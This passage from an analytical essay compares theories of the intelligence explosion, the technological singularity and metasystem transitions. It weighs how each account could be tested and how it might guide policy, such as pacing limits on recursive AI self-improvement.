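Heylighen illustrates the third step with square roots. Starting from 100, repeated square roots give 10, 3.16 and 1.78, and the numbers approach 1, which is its own square root. He makes a similar point with a compiler that speeds up programs and processes its own code. The compiler may run faster afterwards, but its methods for speeding up programs are no better than before. The same is true of Turchin's supercompilation. The speed-ups he gives for the compiler are illustrations, not measurements.

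Chalmers counted Heylighen among seven outright sceptics and complained that he had not really engaged with the argument's premises. Chalmers replied that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, engineers can give AI systems robot bodies and the company of other intelligent systems. They could also simulate an environment along with a brain. Either would take more resources, but the argument would otherwise work as before.

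Chalmers was interested in Heylighen's suggestion that a lack of values could slow an intelligence explosion until it converged on a limit. A system without values cannot tell which changes are worth making. But Heylighen expected AI systems to lack values only because values require a rich environment, so Chalmers answered that the problem would not affect an AI system in such an environment.

This reply shows that a need for bodies and culture does not rule out superhuman AI, but it is less successful as a defence of rapid growth. A robot with a faster processor still has to wait for a crop to ripen or a patient to recover. A simulation avoids the wait only where people already understand the world well enough to simulate it accurately, and researchers often cannot yet simulate what they most want to learn about.

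Chalmers did not directly answer the argument from fixed points, but he answered a similar one. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that if each gain in intelligence is much smaller than the last, the series reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every generation to exceed the one before by at least a fixed amount, *δ*, so the total grows without limit. This rules out McDermott's shrinking gains by definition, but it does not show that each system can build a successor that much better. Chalmers accepted that a critic could still question whether it can, and Heylighen's objection is best read as doing so.

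### The choice of function

The obvious reply to the square-root example is to square the numbers instead. Starting from 100, repeated squaring gives 10,000, then 100 million, and so on without limit. Self-application alone gives no reason to expect one function rather than the other.

| Ability of the successor | Start | Next three values | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* | 100 | 10; 3.16; 1.78 | Falls towards 1 |
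| √*x* | 0.01 | 0.1; 0.32; 0.56 | Rises towards 1 |
| *x*² | 100 | 10,000; 10^8; 10^16 | Rises without limit |
| *x*² | 0.5 | 0.25; 0.06; 0.004 | Falls towards 0 |
| (*x* + 100,000)/2 | 100 | 50,050; 75,025; 87,512.5 | Rises towards 100,000 |

Heylighen's example is an odd model of failed self-improvement, because the numbers fall from the first step. If they measured intelligence, each machine would build one less intelligent than itself. The table also shows that repeated squaring makes numbers above 1 grow without limit and numbers below 1 shrink, so 1 is much like von Neumann's critical level of complexity.

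More generally, let *f*(*x*) be the ability of the successor that a system of ability *x* can build, and suppose that *f* has no sudden jumps. If every system builds a better one, ability rises in every round. It can then approach a limit only at a fixed point, a level where *f*(*x*) = *x*, because at any other level another round would still make a difference. If there is no fixed point above the starting level, ability grows without bound. To predict convergence, Heylighen needs a reason to think that AI design has a fixed point. Neither the square root nor the square function gives any reason to think that it does or does not.

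Self-improvement could reach a fixed point and still produce superintelligence. In the last row of the table, it converges as Heylighen says it should, but at a thousand times the starting level. A defender of the intelligence explosion can therefore accept convergence and argue only about how high the limit is.

A stronger version of Heylighen's argument would rely on memory being finite. A machine with a fixed memory, no input and no randomness has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually return to one of them and repeat itself from then on. The proof is valid but has almost no practical relevance, because a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

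### AI since 2012

In 2012 Heylighen could support his view by pointing to how little progress stand-alone AI had made, but that claim no longer holds. By 2026 he credited language models with "remarkable intelligence" and described their answers as virtually indistinguishable from those of a human expert with very broad knowledge. These models acquired this ability without bodies, so learning does not require the direct contact with the world that he had emphasised.

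He now attributes the success of language models to the text they learned from. Over thousands of years, billions of people observed the world, tested ideas and wrote down what they found. The models learned from these writings, so on this view they learned about the world at second hand. This fits part of his original picture, since AI became powerful by drawing on a network of people. Modern agents also fit it when they search the web, run programs and respond to the results, because they are no longer closed systems.

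Heylighen still expects self-improvement to bring diminishing returns. He grants that AI systems have begun to make software more efficient, which has much the same effect as faster chips. But models have already learned from most of what people have written, and he argues that a system can't learn much about the world beyond its data, no matter how much it works on itself. He compares such a system to a person who reflects too much. She may correct some mistakes, but eventually she has to go out and test her ideas.

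Some evidence supports Heylighen. Zhang and colleagues describe model collapse, in which models trained on text from earlier models produce less varied output over successive generations. Even a tiny share of such text can stop a larger training set from helping. Zhang and colleagues compare this decline to approaching a degenerate fixed point. Model collapse supports Heylighen much better than the square roots do, because researchers found it in real systems.

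But some closed systems do improve a great deal. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of Go and learned entirely by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier. However, the rules of Go determine exactly who has won each game. No such rules exist for judging text, so a model that learns from its own writing can reinforce its own mistakes.

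So isolation alone does not make self-improvement fade. It matters more whether the system can reliably check its results. Heylighen's current position is compatible with this, since he accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems, such as proving theorems, programming and chess. He expects it to help much less with markets, societies or the weather, because there people lack information, which better reasoning cannot replace.

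Given this concession, an explosion in AI design could happen even if Heylighen is right about everything else, provided that enough of the design work resembles chess. Heylighen cites the weak results that Kirgis and colleagues obtained on open-ended research, but these do not settle how much of the design work resembles chess.

### A singularity made of metasystem transitions

The dispute between Heylighen and Chalmers sets two accounts against each other, but other authors have tried to join them. Alexey Potapov did so in *Technological Singularity: What Do We Really Know?* (2018), which Logan and Braga (2020) reprinted in *AI and the Singularity*. He describes the history of evolution by two patterns:

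1. Between one metasystem transition and the next, the systems at the newest level of control grow exponentially in capacity or complexity.
2. The intervals between transitions shrink geometrically, and the growth rate rises geometrically from one transition to the next.

The singularity is the point at which these patterns end. The definition mentions no particular technology, and Potapov insists that it does not depend on superhuman AI. For example, people might use computers for genetic research and so produce cleverer people as well as faster computers, each of which would speed up progress in the other. He believes superhuman AI is the most likely route because it would develop fastest, but he keeps this belief separate so that doubts about it do not count against the singularity itself. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026)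 lists him among the sceptics of singularity arguments, which is misleading because he defends the singularity and expects superhuman AI.

The two patterns do not guarantee infinite growth. Suppose the first stage lasts 100 years and complexity doubles ten times. If every stage lasts half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages fit into 200 years. If the growth rate also doubles from stage to stage, each stage brings another ten doublings, and complexity grows without limit. But if the growth rate rises by only half each time, the stages bring 10, 7.5, 5.6 and so on, for a total of 40 doublings. Complexity then approaches about a trillion times its starting value, even though the transitions keep coming faster. This second case fails Ord's second condition for a singularity, that the gains add up without limit.

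Potapov does not expect anything to become infinite and thinks growth is more likely to follow an S-curve. He uses "True Singularity" for the imaginary date at which the simplest extrapolation reaches infinity, and "Essential Singularity" for a time when the most complex systems are far beyond today's, even if growth has begun to slow. He also makes a numerical prediction about the systems that will emerge from the next transition.

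His evidence for the second pattern is weak. The intervals come from Kurzweil's lists of key events, which are not lists of metasystem transitions. Modis's list, for example, includes the sequencing of the human genome, which put no group of systems under a new controller. Showing that metasystem transitions are accelerating would require a list of them, chosen by a consistent rule and reliably dated.

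The theory does not settle the dispute between Heylighen and Chalmers either. Potapov suggests that the next level could be the control of cultures, perhaps through the Internet or a global brain. But he points out that the theory does not specify the physical form of a new level, just as it could not have predicted that nerves would join DNA as a means of control. It also does not settle whether people will be part of the next system or an inefficient component left behind.

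### The singularity as the result of an explosion

Zhang and colleagues instead treat the singularity as a supposed end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the process.

Chalmers, by contrast, defines "a singularity (or an intelligence explosion)" as a single process. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes a 1983 essay in which Vinge compared the coming change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and then identifies the singularity with runaway self-improvement. But Vinge's comparison describes how little we could understand of the world after the change, and self-improvement is one possible cause of that change. Zhang and colleagues' scheme has separate terms for the cause and the result.

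However, they also call it a chain of causal dependencies, which is too strong if it means that a singularity requires an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil, Vinge and Potapov all describe ways to reach a singularity without one. An explosion can also level off before it produces a singularity.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a system needs an adequate description of itself to improve completely on its own. The engineer Igor Aleksander made a related objection to Chalmers, that nobody could design a mind greater than the human one without complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that engineers might copy a brain without understanding it, or let artificial evolution or machine learning find a different design. AI companies already work in roughly this way, building better and better language models without a full explanation of how any of them works. Self-knowledge may therefore be necessary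 for a machine that improves entirely on its own, the case Zhang and colleagues analyse formally, but a series of systems can improve without it.

### A social intelligence explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, use "explosion" for something closer to a metasystem transition. They think the idea of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. In their view, each earlier explosion of intelligence produced a new social unit. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how the accounts affected the economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

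They see the same pattern inside current AI systems. Two of them had worked with other researchers on a study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models' reasoning resembled a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. The researchers strengthened this pattern and found that it helped cause the models' advantage on hard problems. The pattern grew when developers rewarded the models only for correct answers, without training them to debate.

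Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents. Some groups would have one person and many agents, and others would have many people and one agent. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, divide the work among the copies and combine their results. Evans and colleagues compare the growth of this society to the growth of a city, and want designers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents.

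This is a plausible account of how AI systems may be organised, but it is weaker as an argument against Good. A society of agents can do AI research, and the models of self-improvement that use Jones's equation already describe a growing population of AI researchers. Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research, both for a single mind and for a society of agents.

The evidence doesn't show that humans will remain necessary either. Evans and colleagues write that humans "remain in the loop", but each debate they found took place inside a single model, with no person involved. If good reasoning needs several points of view, a group of AI systems might supply them all. Chalmers had already allowed for this in his reply to Heylighen, where he imagined an AI system surrounded by other intelligent systems.

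Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses "social singularity" for a different event, a break in society that people cause because they expect advanced AI to arrive. Similarly, customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. The break in society could happen even if AI never reached the level that people expected.

### Which account implies which

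None of the three accounts implies another by itself. The next table lists the extra assumptions needed to get from one account to another. It takes the singularity to be change that is too fast to follow.

| From | To | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Singularity | The machines' abilities extend beyond AI design, and people or machines put them to wide use |
| Explosion | Metasystem transition | A new level of control joins many systems; it is not enough for each machine to replace the last |
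| Singularity | Explosion | AI systems that build better AI systems are the cause of the faster change |
| Singularity | Metasystem transition | The change brings existing systems under a new level of control |
| Metasystem transition | Explosion | The controlled systems do AI research, and their successors keep getting better at it |
| Metasystem transition | Singularity | The transition itself is very fast, or each one brings the next much sooner |

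Each account can also be true while the other two are false. Suppose a company keeps one AI system in a sealed computing centre. The system designs a better one, which replaces it and designs a third. Within a year the systems become a thousand times better at designing AI, and then they stop improving. They are poor at everything else, and the company never releases them. This is an intelligence explosion, but it is not a singularity, because life outside continues at its usual pace, or a metasystem transition, because no new level of control has joined separate systems together.

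In a second world, AI never becomes good enough to help design its successors. Human researchers discover cheap fusion power, new materials and treatments for ageing, and each discovery gives other laboratories better tools. Soon new industries appear and disappear faster than anyone can learn about them. This world has a singularity in the sense of accelerating change, but it has no intelligence explosion, and no metasystem transition because the laboratories remain independent. Potapov would not call it a singularity, because his definition includes metasystem transitions.

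In a third case, AI research has stopped and technology changes slowly. Over fifty years, the world's electricity grids join under one control centre, which measures supply and demand everywhere and sets how much each power station produces. Because the centre can coordinate so many stations, people build more small ones until demand is met. Many systems now act as one, and the controlled units have multiplied, as Turchin's law predicts. But no machine designs a better machine, and ordinary people could follow the change as it happened.

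### Rivals and levels of description

All three accounts could also be true of a single system. Suppose a coordinator directs thousands of AI agents in AI research, their discoveries lead to better agents, and the results transform the economy within a few years. One could call this an intelligence explosion because of the loop between AI systems, a singularity because of the accelerating change, or a metasystem transition because of the new level of control. Each description specifies something that the others leave out.

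Part of the dispute over the global brain is of the same kind. We may see a system that improves itself if we consider only an AI company's computers, but we see a network that learns if we include the company's staff, its customers, the makers of its chips and everyone whose writing it used for training. Both descriptions can be accurate, so describing the larger network does not refute the intelligence explosion.

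The accounts conflict when they predict different things for the same system, such as a computing centre that receives no new data from outside. If its machines still went from human-level intelligence to far beyond it, Heylighen would be wrong. If such machines always stalled until people supplied new data or better judgement, an explosion could not leave people behind as Good imagined, though teams of people and AI systems might still progress very rapidly.

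## Whether the accounts can be tested

A sealed computing centre would fairly test Heylighen's account against Good's if both sides agreed beforehand on what to measure. Critics who call the three accounts too abstract to test are complaining that such agreements are rare. To make an account testable, its supporters have to name in advance a quantity to measure, a result that would count against them, and a deadline. The claim that "AI will speed up AI research" lacks all three. A testable version, which could easily prove false, is that if a company's staff and chips stay fixed from 2027, the computing power needed to train a model of a given standard will fall faster in 2028 than in 2027.

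Explaining the past is not enough to test a theory, because anyone who already knows that single cells joined into animals can choose a theory that fits. Past events can still test a theory that was built without using them. Kremer's comparison of regions separated by rising seas was partly such a test.

An intelligence explosion depends on AI systems doing the research, so the deadline for testing it can be set relative to when they start, rather than as a calendar date. Chan and colleagues estimate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. If three years passed after full automation without any acceleration, at least one of their assumptions would be wrong.

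Some versions of the accounts can already be tested. Von Foerster and colleagues named a quantity and a day, and they were wrong. Nordhaus compared his model's predictions with economic data. But a failed date refutes only one curve, and someone who believes in a coming singularity can always fit another. The criticism that the accounts can't be tested is therefore more convincing when aimed at the general ideas than at particular forecasts.

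### One series on three scales

The intelligence explosion may be hard to test, even though it seems the easiest of the three because it concerns something definite, the ability of AI systems. Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what the *A* in the equations of self-improvement should stand for. People who agree that intelligence is real disagree about what it is. For example, the AI researcher François Chollet thinks it is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. Suppose one system scores 90 on a wide range of tasks after training on a trillion words, and another scores 80 after training on a million. Most benchmarks would rank the first higher, but on Chollet's view the second is probably more intelligent.

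Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still have to decide how far apart the systems are. In a made-up example, a company releases a new system every year, and each makes half as many mistakes as the last.

| Year | Average number of tasks per mistake | Logarithm of that number (base 2) | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.3 | 90% |
| 1 | 20 | 4.3 | 95% |
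| 2 | 40 | 5.3 | 97.5% |
| 3 | 80 | 6.3 | 98.75% |
| 4 | 160 | 7.3 | 99.4% |
| Shape | Exponential | Linear | Slowing down |

All three columns describe the same systems. An enthusiast could use the first to show exponential progress, and a sceptic could use the last to show diminishing returns, without either making an arithmetic mistake. Chess ratings have the same problem.

Ord shows that many changes of scale do not affect whether growth has a finite-time singularity. He calls two measures similar if unlimited growth in either implies unlimited growth in the other, as with a number and its logarithm. If one of them becomes infinite at a certain date, so does the other. But growth can be faster than exponential on one measure and not on the other. The sequence 2, 4, 16, 256 grows faster than any exponential, while its base-2 logarithm, 1, 2, 4, 8, grows exponentially.

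The hypothesis is hard to test. We can observe acceleration, but it depends on the scale we use to measure growth. A singularity doesn't depend on the scale in the same way, but no finite set of measurements can establish that one is coming.

Unlike the other two measures, the percentage of correct answers can't go above 100. If the company's systems stopped making mistakes, the number of tasks per mistake would be infinite, but the percentage would be 100. Ord compares this with a singularity that physicists once found at the edge of a black hole, which turned out to be a product of their coordinates. So this is an exception to the rule that real quantities can't become infinite, but it's harmless, because a system that never makes a mistake on one set of tasks may be hopeless at everything else.

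Ord applies this to METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of the length of tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they take people. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas. The tasks also only go up to about 16 hours of human work, so the test stops giving usable results at the level where believers in an intelligence explosion would most want them.

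The problem of scale is serious, but some tests avoid it. If Epoch AI doubled every number on its index, each point would represent half as much progress, and the 15 per cent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would fall to about half that. Each company would still get the same result, because the units of ability cancel out. The test then depends on the relation between research effort and the computing power needed to reach a given standard, and nobody disputes the units of either.

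### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about what evidence could support a forecast of an intelligence explosion. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) distinguished a process that designs things from the things it designs. Cats don't redesign the natural selection that produced them, and although human brains produced science, scientists have much the same brains as the first farmers. With a few exceptions, such as sex and writing, the designer has stayed almost unchanged while the designs improved. An AI system that could rewrite itself completely would end this separation, so Yudkowsky thought past growth curves were a poor guide to what would happen next.

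Hanson preferred to rely on those curves. He treated the coming of humans, farming and industry as earlier jumps in the growth rate, and used them to estimate the size of the next. He complained that Yudkowsky's theory was new and untested, but he also worked out what it implied about history. If it were right, the largest increases in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science.

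For the biological part, Hanson listed five dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells, thread-like bacteria, single cells with a more complex structure, sexual reproduction, and animals. Only the first cells and sexual reproduction match events that Yudkowsky's theory picks out. Turchin's theory would have included at least animals. But fossils mostly preserve the shapes of bodies and reveal little about how fast the capabilities of living things grew, so this is a weak test of either theory.

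In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky then objected that putting farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category nearly settles the question in advance. He gave the example of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One way is to note that Socrates is human and that humans who drink hemlock die. Another is to work out from his biochemistry what the poison will do to his nerves and muscles, which would be possible even if nobody had ever drunk it. Yudkowsky wanted to reason about AI in the second way. Hanson replied that his categories came from research on economic growth, which thousands of people had checked over decades. A reader added that Yudkowsky's category of "optimization process", which covers both evolution and engineers, was just as broad as Hanson's.

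In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson argued that new theories are very easy to invent, so we should first test them on familiar cases, where we know enough to notice if they fail. Someone with a theory of how Einstein made his discoveries should check whether it also explains ordinary insights. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted the arrival of human intelligence using theories tested only on what came before it. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have predicted it well.

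Yudkowsky's best reply was that a theory can fit all the familiar cases without settling what will happen in the future. For example, we can describe the steady improvement of computer chips as growth over time, as the result of rising investment, or as the work of researchers who think at human speed. All three descriptions fit, but they imply different outcomes if computers had been able to run human-level researchers from 1970 on, which is the case that matters for an intelligence explosion.

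Hanson pointed to his model of an economy with machine workers. Yudkowsky found that Hanson had left out minds faster than ours and taken progress in chips as given. He asked how many new assumptions one could add to a tested model before it became an untested one. Hanson answered that economists normally begin with a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with how fast they think. Yudkowsky replied that a hundred times as many researchers do not achieve as much as the original group working for a hundred times as long.

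We can test the last point on familiar cases. Jones's *λ* measures how much research gains from extra researchers working at the same time, and economists can estimate it without waiting for superhuman machines. This makes the two positions less opposed than they seemed. We can reason about causes to find which quantities matter, then follow Hanson's rule and measure them now, in ordinary research. Cunningham and colleagues do roughly this when they break the feedback loop into separate elasticities. Hanson was right that Yudkowsky had not done such work. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection had not met diminishing returns in building brains, largely on the evidence that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Hanson fairly called this far from sufficient.

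Yudkowsky listed some outcomes that his analysis ruled out. One was an AI system that programmers pushed slightly past the level of a very smart human and that then kept improving smoothly, without an explosion. Another was an economy of specialised AI systems that traded skills and improved together, with no single system able to do everything a person can.

He set no deadline, but we can compare the list with what has happened. Chan and colleagues describe AI progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady, and companies have achieved it mostly through human effort. This counts somewhat against Yudkowsky, who thought a smooth rise to average human ability was possible but unlikely. It is hard to say whether AI has reached the level at which he ruled out further smooth progress, because the same systems beat experts at some tasks and fail at others. He did better on specialisation,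 where he doubted that a system could do biology research like a person without also being able to learn many other jobs. Today's leading models are general.

### A doubling time of less than half a year

Supporters of the metasystem transition have made few numerical predictions, but Potapov makes some in the article that Logan and Braga reprinted. He accepts the philosopher Karl Popper's criterion that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, and argues that the singularity, defined by metasystem transitions, meets it. He predicts that another transition will most likely occur within a certain time range, that the new system's complexity will then double in less than half a year, and that within a few decades it will exceed any existing control system's.

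A quantity that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year and about a millionfold in ten. But "complexity" could mean many things. If the new system is a global brain and we measure its complexity by the number of people in it, the result would refute Potapov, because world population at its present growth rate takes about eighty years to double. If we use the share of research computing power that OpenAI uses for AI coding, the result would confirm his claim, because a hundredfold rise in six months is a doubling time of less than a month.

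The problem of scale also applies here. Suppose the number of AI agents in a network doubles every eight months. The number of possible connections between them is roughly proportional to the square of the number of agents, so it doubles every four months. The prediction therefore succeeds if complexity is measured by the number of possible connections, but not if it is measured by the number of agents.

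Testing Potapov's prediction also requires deciding whether a transition has happened. People who accept Turchin's theory can reasonably disagree about this, as they can about the Internet. If the Internet counts as a transition and its growth is too slow, the prediction is false. A defender could reply that the real transition is still to come, but if rapid growth is what makes a transition real, no result could count against the prediction.

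A better version would name a candidate now, such as groups of AI agents under a coordinator. It would specify what to count, perhaps the number of agents at work, and require the doubling time to stay below six months for five years, starting before 2040. Judges who had not seen the growth figures would decide whether the coordinator controlled the agents. Potapov would probably not accept such a narrow test, because he argues that the failure of any specific scenario does not count against the general idea. That position is consistent with his definition, but it leaves few ways to show that he is wrong.

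Even a clear failure of Potapov's prediction would barely count against Turchin's theory. Potapov notes that the theory has no timeline, so he had to add one. If complexity took ten years to double, we should give up his assumptions about timing, but the result would be just as consistent with the idea that evolution proceeds by new levels of control.

### Sixty years without an explosion

The most direct claim that the intelligence explosion has failed its tests came at the end of 2025. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that sixty years after Good's paper there have been "exactly zero instances" of what he described. El Louadi supports this with four claims:

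1. No AI system has improved itself in a sustained way without human help, and attempts level off after one or two rounds.
2. People, not AI systems, produced every major advance in the design of AI models between 2023 and 2025.
3. The curve of AI progress has no point at which it suddenly bends upwards.
4. Each gain costs more than the last, although an explosion should make gains cheaper.

The first claim has held up best, and Zhang and colleagues' findings on self-improving systems support it. As part of his evidence, El Louadi notes that the gains of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models level off after a few extra steps of reasoning. But this is weak evidence about whether successors would keep improving, because a model that reasons longer about a problem is not building a successor.

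The second claim describes 2025 better than 2026. El Louadi quotes a review according to which humans control everything that matters "at every stage". By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research work. Chan and colleagues also report that an automated system proposed research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. A workshop paper is a much smaller achievement than a new kind of AI model, and GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. None of this evidence shows an AI system inventing a major new design on its own. But the human share of the work is shrinking, as we would expect before an intelligence explosion, though this could also happen without an explosion following.

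The third claim depends on a graph that could not have shown a bend. El Louadi explains that he calculated its line of "observed" progress from the growth in computing power used for training, using a published formula that predicts a model's errors from that computing power, rather than plotting test results. Since the computing power grew exponentially, the formula gives a straight line on his graph. If AI systems had made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the line would have looked the same. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is also newer evidence of a change of pace.

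For the fourth claim, El Louadi compares spending on research with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Yearly spending rose from 52 billion dollars in 2020 to a projected 250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain in scores fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the maximum score is 100 per cent, so a model that already scores 90 could not gain 16 points. Smaller gains can also be as large in relative terms, since going from 90 to 95 halves a model's errors just as going from 80 to 90 does. The falling gains may therefore be due more to how the test is scored than to falling returns to research.

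A rise in the research effort needed for each gain would not refute the hypothesis, because Good's argument doesn't imply that this effort should fall while people still do most of the research. The useful comparison is between the growth of research effort and the growth of its output. Cunningham and colleagues take these growth rates to be about equal.

El Louadi expects the reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and answers that after sixty years the absence should at least make us more sceptical. This would be right if the hypothesis implied that we should have seen an explosion by now. But someone who believes that an explosion will follow once AI does all AI research and someone who believes that it won't would both have expected no explosion before 2025, because AI was not doing all the research. The sixty years therefore favour neither view, though they do count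 against anyone who expected such machines to arrive much earlier.

He also mentions that the word "ultraintelligence" has largely disappeared from serious AI research. But according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the idea of AI that improves itself has gone from philosophical speculation to an active research priority.

### Observations for and against each account

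Researchers could now measure several quantities that would help decide whether an explosion is possible, including how much computing power experiments need. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in large models, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones. Most of the relevant data are inside AI companies, so outsiders can't yet test this themselves.

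A company is unlikely to stop buying chips for an experiment, but it could give one group of AI researchers a fixed supply and see whether their progress speeds up. This would be a test on a familiar case, as Hanson recommended.

The milder form of Vinge's prediction horizon can be tested with forecasts. Hanson points out in *Test Near, Apply Far* that the best way to test a forecasting method is to collect many similar forecasts over a short time. Forecasters could answer the same kinds of question about technology every year, and we could check whether their accuracy falls sharply once superhuman AI exists. The strong form, that nothing is predictable, would be false if forecasters still did better than chance after that.

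The table divides the singularity into accelerating change and the prediction horizon because different observations are relevant to each. The last column lists what each account does not cover, so an account's failure to predict those things is not evidence against it.

| Account | Would support it | Would count against it | Cannot be asked to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | With a fixed supply of chips and no extra staff, AI systems repeatedly halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given standard, each time faster than the last | AI systems do all the research for three years, and each halving takes longer than the last | The date when AI systems will be able to do all the research |
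| Singularity as accelerating change | A measure chosen today, such as computing power per dollar, doubles faster over the next ten years than over the last ten | The doubling time gets longer, and no new technology shortens it again | Which technology will replace the present one |
| Singularity as prediction horizon | Forecasts about technology become much less accurate once superhuman AI exists | Forecasters do as well as before on the same kinds of question | What superhuman minds will decide to do |
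| Metasystem transition | Independent judges agree that a new level of control has joined many systems, and the number of those systems then rises | In most new cases the systems multiply long before anything controls them, or fail to multiply afterwards | When the next transition will happen, and what the new level will be made of |

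## Whether the accounts can guide decisions

Suppose a town learns that its river will flood sometime in the next hundred years. The forecast may be right, but the mayor can do little with it. An engineer then adds that water reaches the lowest street six hours after the gauge upstream passes four metres, and that opening a sluice would send most of the water into a field. The mayor can now choose whether to open the sluice, has a reason to open it, and can use the gauge to decide when.

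To guide decisions, an account of runaway growth has to give a reason to choose one available option over another, identify something the decision-maker can change, and indicate when to act. The growth itself may be beyond anyone's control, as rain is beyond a mayor's. Values have to come from elsewhere, since a flood forecast doesn't show whether houses matter more than a farmer's field. Testing an account requires a measurement and a deadline, but no choice between options.

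### Restrictions on self-improvement

Ord gives several reasons recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous. It could speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research and society's response. A single AI system with bad aims could corrupt all its successors. Larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A company a few months ahead of its rivals could turn that lead into a much larger one.

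He then lists restrictions that a legislature, an industry or a single company might adopt. He doesn't choose between them or say which danger each one addresses, though this is fairly clear for most of them.

| Restriction | Danger it would reduce | What the rule would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Careful monitoring | Capabilities outrun safety research and society's response | Which figures companies report, and to whom |
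| Meaningful human control | One system corrupts its successors | Which decisions people keep |
| A limit on the rise in capability per month | Jumps too large to learn from | The scale for measuring capability |
| Enforced pauses at set levels of capability | Jumps too large to learn from | Who ends a pause, and on what evidence |
| Bans on certain approaches | Depends on the approach | Which approaches |

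The speed limit depends on the scale used to measure progress, although it sounds the most precise. If a model's score rises from 90 to 95 per cent in a month, the score grows by about 6 per cent, but the number of tasks it attempts per mistake doubles. A limit of 10 per cent a month would allow the change if it applied to the score, but not if it applied to tasks per mistake.

Generation time is a variable in the equations that a government could regulate more easily, because there is an agreed way to measure it. If each generation of AI systems doubles ability and takes a month, ability rises about 4,000-fold in a year. If a law required six months of testing before a model could help to build its successor, ability would rise only fourfold. Companies might respond by making larger improvements in each generation, and the equations don't show whether the extra safety would be worth the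 delay.

### Preparations that cannot wait

Besides restrictions, another possible response is preparation. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They worry mainly about how people would make decisions at that speed. If the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

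Their forecast doesn't require AI progress to sustain itself. They estimate that each year the computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold, while the computing power needed to run a model of a given standard falls about tenfold. The AI workforce could therefore grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. If AI and people did equal amounts of research at the start of a year, the total would be about 13 times as large at the end. Progress would speed up by less than that if researchers had to wait for experiments, as they do in drug development.

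MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend six preparations:

1. Prevent extreme concentrations of power, for instance by spreading data centres and chip-making across democratic countries.
2. Make it more likely that the people who control superintelligence are responsible, competent and accountable.
3. Build AI tools now that help people to reason, negotiate and make decisions.
4. Remove obstacles to using advanced AI, such as needless bureaucracy in government.
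5. Start designing institutions for new problems, such as the rights of digital beings and property claims in space.
6. Help people to understand the intelligence explosion and the problems it would bring.

One argument against leaving these problems to a superintelligence, even if it would handle them better, is that some will arrive before it does and some solutions work only in advance. For example, two countries that don't know which of them will lead both have a reason to sign an agreement to share power, but once one of them is far ahead, it has much less to gain from signing.

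The first recommendation is the closest to practical guidance for a government, because governments influence where companies build data centres. Its drawback is that the more countries have advanced data centres, the more governments have to agree before anyone can enforce a pause. The second is much less useful, because almost everyone would prefer competent leaders even without a theory of intelligence explosions.

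### Thresholds and calls for pacing

Restrictions that begin later need a trigger. Anthropic has a threshold of twofold acceleration, which AI would meet by compressing two years of progress into one. Progress can double in speed without an explosion, but the threshold is still useful because having half as much time to study each advance is a problem for a safety team, whether or not the acceleration continues.

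Whether a company's pace of progress has doubled depends on the baseline year. Suppose a company makes 10 units of progress in 2024, 15 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. Its pace has more than doubled since 2024 but not since 2025. A company that kept moving the baseline forward could accelerate for years without reaching its threshold. Someone also has to decide in advance what the company will do when it reaches the threshold.

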